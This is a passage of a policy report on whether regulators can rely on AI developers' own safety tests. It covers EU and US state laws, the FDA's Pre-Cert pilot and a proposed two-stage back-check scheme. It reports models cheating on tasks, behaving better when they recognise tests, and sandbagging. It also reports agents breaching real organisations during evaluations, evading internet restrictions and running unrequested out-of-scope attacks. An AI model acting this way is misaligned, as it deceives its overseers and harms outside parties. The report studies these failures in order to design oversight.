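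Article 55 of the Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow official European standards, and Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's legal effect when it says that signing the Code brings this presumption.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides whether to use these powers.

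The AI Office relies on developers roughly as the FDA relied on fish processors, but without the yearly visits, because the Code sets no schedule for the AI Office to test anything.

### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They could comply by truthfully stating that none were. They can make these disclosures in a system card, and no official reviews the results before release.

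SB 53 resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, because a company that breaks its own published rules also breaks the law. But their model required a government agency to approve the rules first. Under SB 53, a developer can write an undemanding framework and comply with it fully. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less, since the state can enforce every specific promise.

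The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the main duties cover. Only the state's attorney general can sue. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to hold developers accountable.

The rules on honesty may prove more useful than the penalty for breaking a framework. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It also may not retaliate against safety staff who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Employees' apparent silence was part of the 737 MAX failure. Legal protection removes one reason for staying silent, though it does not guarantee that someone will speak up.

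#### Auditors under SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two more laws, which regulate auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one to release a model, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, an audit performed to the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

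CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under an earlier version of the bill, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of the approved private bodies had certified its model, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and also to look for a lenient certifier. The legislature removed the presumption, which leaves developers with less incentive to seek an audit.

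SB 813 lets developers pay these organisations at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. That ban is sensible but probably not enough, because a developer that can choose its auditor can create the same pressure that distorted audits in Gujarat without writing it into a contract.

AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. They must follow rules on independence, but the legislature weakened one of them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. Of California's three laws, AB 1405 comes closest to a licensing law, although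 it covers auditors rather than AI models.

The two laws may matter more later. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and California's laws to lay the groundwork for audit requirements.

### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly follows SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. These developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. They must also register with the state, but the state does not approve a model's test results as part of registration.

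Illinois' SB 315 requires audits from 2028, whereas California regulates auditors without requiring anyone to use them. An audit law can improve the evidence about how a company tests its models, but it creates a licensing system only if companies must pass an audit before releasing a model.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed. INPO also relied on embarrassment, but it was backed by the NRC, a regulator with legal powers.

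### Whether any of this is a licence

| Measure | What a developer must do with its own test results | Whether a good result permits anything | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Report them to the AI Office before release | Yes, but only under the company's own promise; no official approval | Required of signatories, with exceptions; the Commission can obtain access |
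| California SB 53 | Publish a summary at release | No | Developer discloses whether it used any |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | No, though an audit can be evidence in court | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing | No | Only registered auditors may sell certain audits from 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish how it assesses and manages severe risks | No | A state office oversees developers |
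| Illinois SB 315 | Face audits from 2028 | No | Audits |
| White House accord | Nothing that the law can enforce | No | External auditors, voluntary |

None of these measures is a licence like the ones required for a reactor or an airliner. American states do not use developers' tests to decide whether to grant permission, because they do not require it. This avoids one danger seen in the other industries, where official approval could make a weak self-assessment look more trustworthy than it was. But a regulator who finds a test unconvincing also has no approval to withhold.

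### How reliable the tests are

#### Scoring and faulty questions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted tasks on which the model cheated as failed, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as passed.

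Both methods have some merit. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to do it honestly, and finding a way to cheat can take skill. But the top of the range is about 24 times the bottom. If a developer had set a safety threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below it or far above it depending on the scoring rule. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper figure should not be taken literally.

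OpenAI found a different fault when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores.

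SWE-bench Verified measures programming skill rather than danger, and it had many users who could find its mistakes. A private safety test, such as one of weapons knowledge, would have far fewer, so similar faults could last longer. Wrongly rejecting correct answers is especially worrying in a safety test because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

#### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models released since then may be better at this.

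Suppose a model would behave harmfully in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators would then see harmful behaviour in only 1% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would measure that 1% more precisely without bringing it closer to 5%. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily change its behaviour, but evaluators have to rule out the possibility that it does.

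Samwald and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk. The Code directs developers to minimise the risk of deception during tests, including sandbagging (a model deliberately performing below its ability), but leaves the method to them.

#### Tests that affected real organisations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and found that the agents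 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

These incidents weaken the case for letting developers run such tests unobserved. A company that does not notice its test has reached the outside world may also misjudge what the test measured. In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed the breaches itself.

SB 53 might not have required either company to report these incidents to the state. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

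#### When outsiders tested the same model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier, on targets outside the permitted scope. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results support OpenAI's view that Astra was unusually dangerous in cybersecurity. Besides what Astra could do, the Institute measured what it did without being asked, which a capability threshold can miss. The results do not show how often the released version, with its safeguards on, would behave this way.

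Scores can also depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that do not measure danger. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 99.9% when Astra used context-management features that OpenAI had designed, but 62.7% on the standard set-up it uses to compare models. Both scores are genuine, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's description would not know that the set-up made such a difference.

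Neither comparison back-checks a developer's safety tests. The Institute ran different tests from OpenAI's, so its results cannot show how often OpenAI's evaluators make mistakes. The published outside tests may also be the more favourable ones. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators who see non-public information usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

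*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that a group of evaluators has proposed its own minimum terms, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw.

### What developers have changed

After the July breaches, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training.

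OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can lead to a costly decision. However, OpenAI's failures were receiving intense public attention at the time, so the decision does not show what the company would do with a similar result when it was receiving less attention.

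The most important change so far is Anthropic's promise to accept third-party evaluators embedded in the company, whatever its competitors do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for such evaluators in AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it.

Embedded evaluators could correct several of the weaknesses described above. They could watch how staff choose tasks and score cheating, see results that never reach a system card, and notice a misconfigured test while it is still running. Their closest counterparts are the NRC's resident inspectors, but the NRC employs those inspectors, and a plant owner cannot send them away. Embedded evaluators will work inside AI companies by invitation, so their value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find without the company's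 consent.

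## Whether two-stage reliance could work for AI safety evaluations

Neither the US nor the EU licenses AI models, so a regulator that wanted to rely on developers' tests in two stages would have to design the arrangement from scratch. The nearest software precedent is an FDA pilot that ran from 2017 to 2022. It explored whether the agency could assess medical software companies instead of reviewing each of their products in full.

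### The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

The American framework for medical devices dates from 1976 and suits products that change little once they are on sale, whereas software companies update their products constantly. Under the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) programme, the FDA would have started with an "excellence appraisal" of the company, then decided how much review each product needed, carried out a shorter review before sale and monitored the product in use, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*.

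The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two kinds of test. Staff first went back to applications they had already reviewed and asked whether a summary of the company's appraisal could replace some of the software documents. They then compared new applications from volunteers with "mock" versions built from the appraisal and the shorter review. Every product still went through the ordinary review, so the FDA did not rely on the appraisal or the shorter review while testing them, much like a supervisor during a bank's parallel run. Only nine companies took part, because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more.

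The tests produced little evidence. The FDA limited them to a legal route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device, and few of the nine companies' products qualified. It could not make participants hand over anything the law did not already require. Any special rules it wrote for a participant's product would also have covered equivalent products from companies it had never appraised. The FDA concluded that the programme was impractical without new legal powers. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), says at least one expert had warned the agency of this early on.

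New powers would not have solved all of the FDA's problems. The agency started the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and found the results too vague to support decisions. It collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, from complaints to software defects. In 2019, according to Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA*, the agency thought that appraising a company might be enough to let some software onto the market. By 2022 it had decided that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. It also could not yet say which low-risk products might go without a review.

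The pilot is still a rare case of a regulator testing a form of reliance and then not adopting it. Declining to adopt it was easy because the ordinary review had continued throughout the pilot.

#### What the FDA has done since

In 2022 Congress let manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in an application. The plan describes the changes a company expects to make and how it will assess them. A change that fits the plan needs no new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

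The FDA has refused to go much further. On 1 April 2026 it rejected an October 2025 proposal from Harrison.ai, which makes AI tools for radiology, to let companies with one cleared product release certain others without a review if they studied them afterwards. The company argued in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* that the change would reduce delays and costs that restrict American access to AI.

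Its reasons are directly relevant to AI evaluations. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA reviewed every product it had cleared in one category over several years and found that it had put all the applications on hold, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a similar product on the market. All the products were eventually cleared, so the faults were fixable, but a company's earlier success was a poor guide to whether its next set of tests would be sound.

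In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the discussion paper is not policy. The discussion paper's central idea is to examine the product, whereas Pre-Cert began with the company.

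### What each proposal would have a regulator trust

Proposals for AI mostly accept that someone has to examine the model. They disagree about whose word the regulator should take for the result.

| Proposal | What the regulator would trust | What it would still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audits | A private auditor with access to company secrets | Whether the auditor is independent and competent |
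| Independent verification organisations | A private body that meets official criteria | Whether the body applies the criteria strictly |
| Safety cases | The developer's argument that the model is safe enough | Each important step of the argument and the tests behind it |
| Statistical certification | A calculated upper limit on the failure rate | Whether the test inputs resemble real use |
| Public testing of critical risks | Its own staff, or experts it appoints | Its own competence |

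Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, an auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses one system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level. A regulator that accepted a first-level audit would therefore still rely partly on the company, through the auditor.

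They also propose an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's verification organisations will need something similar, because developers can choose and pay them.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot help a novice make a virus because it failed laboratory tasks covering the hardest steps, even when skilled testers tried to draw out its best performance. If the tasks leave out a hard step, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if every score is correct. The justification that developers send the EU's AI Office already resembles a safety case. A regulator can use a safety case to find the few tests on which the conclusion depends and repeat those first, but cannot rely on the argument instead of repeating them.

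#### Certification by statistics

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set the highest acceptable failure rate for an AI system and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. They model this on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

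The tool makes many small random changes to an input, such as an image, and each time records the system's confidence score for its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, the tool can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It repeats this for other inputs and averages the results. On small networks of about 300 artificial neurons, the estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations that took hours.

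Separating the political choice of an acceptable risk from the technical measurement improves on the undefined "desired results" of 1985. The method fits Levy and Perl's example, an automatic braking system, much better than it fits a general-purpose model, because a brake has a limited range of inputs and it is clear when its response is wrong. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, yet developers' tests for weapons and cyber risks largely concern deliberate misuse. They also acknowledge that the assumption about the input distribution does not always hold, for example when a language model receives misspelt text.

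#### Public or private testers

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose deciding who should run an evaluation by asking first how critical it is, and then who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do it. How critical an evaluation is depends on how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify the developer's claims and how sensitive the information is.

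Stein and colleagues derived this test from nine existing regimes. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies collect and judge much of the evidence. Private firms do most of this work for radio devices and company accounts, where the potential harm is lower and there are far more things to check. For AI, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's management and security, and run standard benchmarks, under public oversight.

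The comparison describes what governments do and, by its own account, does not show whether those practices work. It also classes aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, although the FAA had delegated most of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. A regime classed as public can therefore still leave much of the judging to the company.

### A two-stage scheme, worked through

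As an illustration, suppose a law required developers to get a regulator's permission before using or releasing a model above a certain level of ability.

In stage one, the developer sends the regulator a full list of its evaluations, with the results, the test materials and the exact version of the model. The regulator then picks a random sample of the evaluations and repeats them. The two sides agree beforehand that results match if they fall on the same side of the developer's danger threshold and differ by no more than a set margin. The regulator bases its decision only on its own tests.

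The developer doesn't know which evaluations the regulator will repeat, so it has a reason to run all of them carefully. Hiding the test questions as well usually helps. In a simulation of AI companies, evaluators and customers, Dave and colleagues found that keeping details of a benchmark private brought its scores closer to customers' satisfaction in most cases and moved them further apart in a few. They treat this as a hypothesis for others to test.

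#### What 40 agreements show

Suppose the regulator repeats 40 evaluations of one type and agrees with the developer on all 40. If the repeats are independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of disagreement is 7.5% by the rule of three (3/40), or about 7% by exact calculation. If the developer had run 300 evaluations of this type, the regulator could still disagree on as many as 20 of them.

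| True rate of disagreement | Chance that all 40 repeats agree |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.5% |

A perfect score is good evidence against widespread carelessness or dishonesty, because a developer with one unreliable result in ten would almost certainly fail. But the errors that matter most are rare. If one evaluation in 100 wrongly cleared a dangerous ability, the regulator would have a two-in-three chance of finding none of these errors. It would have to repeat 299 evaluations for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 2,995 if the error affected one evaluation in 1,000.

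The same rule would also fail some honest developers. AI models give varying answers, so two careful teams will sometimes disagree. If they disagree 2% of the time, a sound developer has less than a 50% chance of matching on all 40 repeats. The regulator could allow one disagreement, but would then need 64 repeats to keep the limit at 7%.

The regulator would need about 40 repeats for each type of evaluation on which it wanted to rely, because a developer might test biology well and deception badly. If the regulator split 40 repeats evenly among biology, cybersecurity, automated research and deception, it would have ten of each, and ten agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of 26%.

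#### Stage two

The regulator now accepts the developer's results for the types of evaluation where the two sets of results agreed, and continues to do its own tests for the rest. It also keeps repeating a small hidden sample of evaluations of the accepted types. If a fifth of a developer's results became unreliable, ten repeats would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If one in 20 did, the chance would be 40%. The small sample can therefore detect a collapse in standards but may miss a slow decline.

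Under this scheme the regulator has a baseline, back-checks and working testers from the first day, unlike most of the regulators in the six cases. If it decides in advance when stage two ends, it also knows what would make it stop relying on industry.

### When reliance should lapse

The FAA gave Boeing three years at a time. Suppose a regulator did the same for an AI developer, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. Three years contain 36/4 = 9 doublings, and

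2^9 = 512

If a developer's best model could manage two-hour tasks at the start, its best model at the end might manage 1,024-hour tasks, or about half a year of full-time work. Even if progress were half as fast, task length would grow 23-fold. The tests that the regulator repeated in stage one would have measured a very different kind of system from the developer's best model at the end.

A shorter term would not solve this, because the regulator would have to renew every four months to keep growth in task length within a factor of two. The FAA took an average of 335 days to close a complaint about pressure on Boeing's staff, and in that time task length would grow almost sevenfold. Renewal should depend on how much has changed, and elapsed time is a poor measure of that.

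Three events could each end the reliance until the regulator has repeated a new sample:

- The developer has a new model, or changes an existing one by more than an agreed amount.
- A model reaches a stated level of ability, such as tasks twice as long as those in stage one.
- An incident casts doubt on the tests, such as a model breaking out of an evaluation or a serious misuse that the developer had judged impossible.

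To set the "agreed amount", the regulator could borrow the FDA's change control plans. A developer would list the routine updates it expects to make and how it will check them, and those updates would not restart the process. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

The new-model trigger should apply when staff begin to use a model for real work, rather than when the model is released to the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced models internally first, and may never release some of them. A model that helps to write its successor, or that has access to a company's own computers, can cause harm before any customer uses it. Existing laws may allow this earlier trigger, since Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal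 texts and found that most could be read to cover internal use.

If the developer's tests underestimate a model, they will also fail to show that it has reached the ability trigger, so the regulator should run that one measurement itself. It should also set a final date, perhaps a year ahead, so that reliance ends by default if everyone overlooks a triggering event. The date would be only a backstop, because the assumed pace allows for an eightfold increase within a year.

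### Whether the tests can support reliance

Two teams can agree perfectly on the results of a test that does not predict harm. AI safety has no accepted outcome measure for checking whether a test does, because the worst outcomes have not happened. People might also ask a model an enormous range of things. The FDA doubts that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs is practical even for medical devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Forty repeated evaluations represent only the developer's list, which may leave out the use that matters.

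A partial answer is to make developers predict something that others can check, as bank supervisors do with trading models. Before a release, a developer could state how often its safeguards will fail in 1,000 attempts by outsiders to get past them, and the regulator could then commission the attempts. Such failures are common enough to count. Research cited by Levy and Perl found that small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. The regulator would stop accepting results from a developer whose predictions were repeatedly too optimistic. This would test a developer's judgement on frequent failures but would not measure catastrophic ones.

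Monitoring after release could supply other outcomes. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. That may be reasonable when doctors can notice an error and stop using the device, but even radiologists often can't tell when the software is wrong. When the FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition, it pointed out that a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right about a mammogram. And if a model has already helped someone make a weapon, withdrawing the model won't undo that.

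#### Models that behave differently under test

The most damaging objection to the scheme is that a model that recognises evaluations and behaves well in them will do so for the regulator as well as for the developer. Their results will then agree 40 times out of 40, and the regulator will become more confident without good reason.

The regulator could respond by planting known faults. One team would secretly train a model to hide a dangerous ability or a bad habit, and the developer's evaluators would have to find it. Even if they found the fault in ten out of ten such models, their chance of missing the next one could still be as high as 26%. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Testers could also study a model's inner workings as well as its answers, or use records of real conversations that are hard to tell from ordinary use.

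These methods are promising but unproven as grounds for a licence. For now, regulators would be wiser to leave tests of a model's intentions and honesty out of stage two. Tests of knowledge and skill are better candidates because a developer can train a model to do its best and see whether the score rises, though a model might hold back on these tests too.

#### Results that do not carry over

An evaluation describes one version of one model. The FDA's experience with radiology software counts against the argument that the regulator would be relying on the developer's skill at testing, which should last longer. Companies with cleared products kept submitting faulty tests for new ones, and the FDA noted that the expertise and methods needed for one medical use may not suit another.

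Given this objection, the scheme could work only in a modest form. Reliance should cover a particular type of evaluation, and each new model should require a fresh hidden sample. If stage one had required 40 repeats, perhaps ten would be enough for a close successor, while a model with new abilities should go through stage one again. The saving would be much smaller than the one Pre-Cert offered, but the developer would have earned it with evidence about the type of evaluation being relied on.

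### Whether firms and regulators could make it work

The peer pressure that INPO relied on is likely to be weaker among AI developers, which are fewer than nuclear utilities and compete directly for customers. They might gain business from a rival's failure, and a company that helps to judge a competitor's model would learn that competitor's secrets. But a serious accident could still turn the public against all of them.

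With so few AI developers, a regulator can also examine each one closely, whereas a regulator of thousands of factories has to sample. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the checking in concentrated industries. But half a dozen developers are too few to randomly assign some to the scheme and compare them with the rest. The regulator could instead randomly choose which of each developer's evaluations to repeat.

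#### Staff

To rely on five types of evaluation, a regulator would need about 200 repeat tests for each developer, and staff to run them. If each repeat took two people one week, that would be 400 person-weeks per developer, or about nine full-time staff for a year. Six developers would require just over 50 staff. But Stein and colleagues think examining a single threat may take up to a dozen people. If each repeat took 12 people one week, six developers would require more than 300 full-time staff.

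Their own estimates are similarly broad. They took the number of staff American regulators use to check other high-risk industries and scaled it to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They call these first approximations and concede that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. Still, the order of magnitude is hundreds of people, and developers would like to hire many of them.

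A regulator could start with the one or two types of evaluation where an error would do the most harm, and rely on no others. It could also keep a pool of outside experts to call on when several models arrive at once, as Stein and colleagues suggest. The regulator should assign these experts and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. A lack of staff for stage one should not be a reason to begin stage two, because the regulator would then be relying on developers out of necessity, regardless of any early results.

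#### Withdrawal

Once a regulator has accepted a developer's results for a few years, the arrangement becomes hard to end. The developer's products depend on quick approval, the regulator's testers have moved to other work, and officials would have to admit that they had trusted the wrong tests. OSHA, for example, let workplaces stay in its voluntary programme after workers had died there.

The scheme deals with this mainly by making reliance lapse after a trigger unless the regulator renews it. The continuing sample also keeps some testers in practice. The regulator should keep enough capacity to test at least one major model in full each year, as the FDA kept its ordinary review running during Pre-Cert. But a regulator could still renew reliance after every trigger without checking carefully, and a government that wanted its companies to stay ahead might encourage this. Publishing the number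 of repeats and disagreements each time would make careless renewals harder to hide.

### The case for direct government testing

If a regulator needs several hundred testers to check developers' work, it might do better to run the most important tests itself. Government testers do not depend on the developer for their pay. They can also hold security clearances, which matters when a test involves classified knowledge of weapons or would show a reader how to misuse the model. Under Stein and colleagues' criteria, public bodies should run such tests, at least while the risks are uncertain and no standard method exists.

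Public testing may also be the best preparation for relying on others. In several of the industries studied, including aviation and medical devices, officials learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote clearer standards and then handed more of the auditing to private firms. A regulator that has never tested a model would struggle to write such standards or recognise a weak result.

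Governments have their own weaknesses as testers. They hire slowly and may pay too little to attract specialists. A developer knows how its model works and can try hundreds of variations while an agency is still arranging access. If a single public tester overlooked a type of problem, it would miss that problem in every model it examined. And a government that hopes to use a model for defence, or to beat another country's companies, has reason to want a favourable result. The case for direct government testing is therefore strongest for a short list of severe risks, alongside the developer's wider tests.

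### The case for leaving evaluation to developers

The opposite view is that regulators should stay out of the testing. Developers have the access, computing power and knowledge of each model, and they can change a test the day after they find a flaw in it. An official method might be out of date before it took effect. Approval could also make a weak test seem more reliable than it is. Harrison.ai's complaint about radiology software applies more widely. When a review delays a useful product, people who would have benefited go without it, even if nobody records them.

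Some critics add that the precedents are misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Common objections to the analogy are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it develops quickly and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a poor fit can be instructive because it shows which policies will not transfer. The four-year accreditation once used at nuclear plants is a good example of such a policy.

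The case for leaving evaluation to developers is strong for ordinary faults. If a model writes bad code or gives clumsy answers, customers will notice and can switch to a competitor, so the developer has a strong reason to test well. The case is much weaker for dangers to people who never chose to use the model. A developer gains from an early release and bears only part of the harm from a disaster, and the public cannot tell a careful test from a careless one until the harm is done. Most of the evaluations that a regulator would want to repeat test for these dangers.
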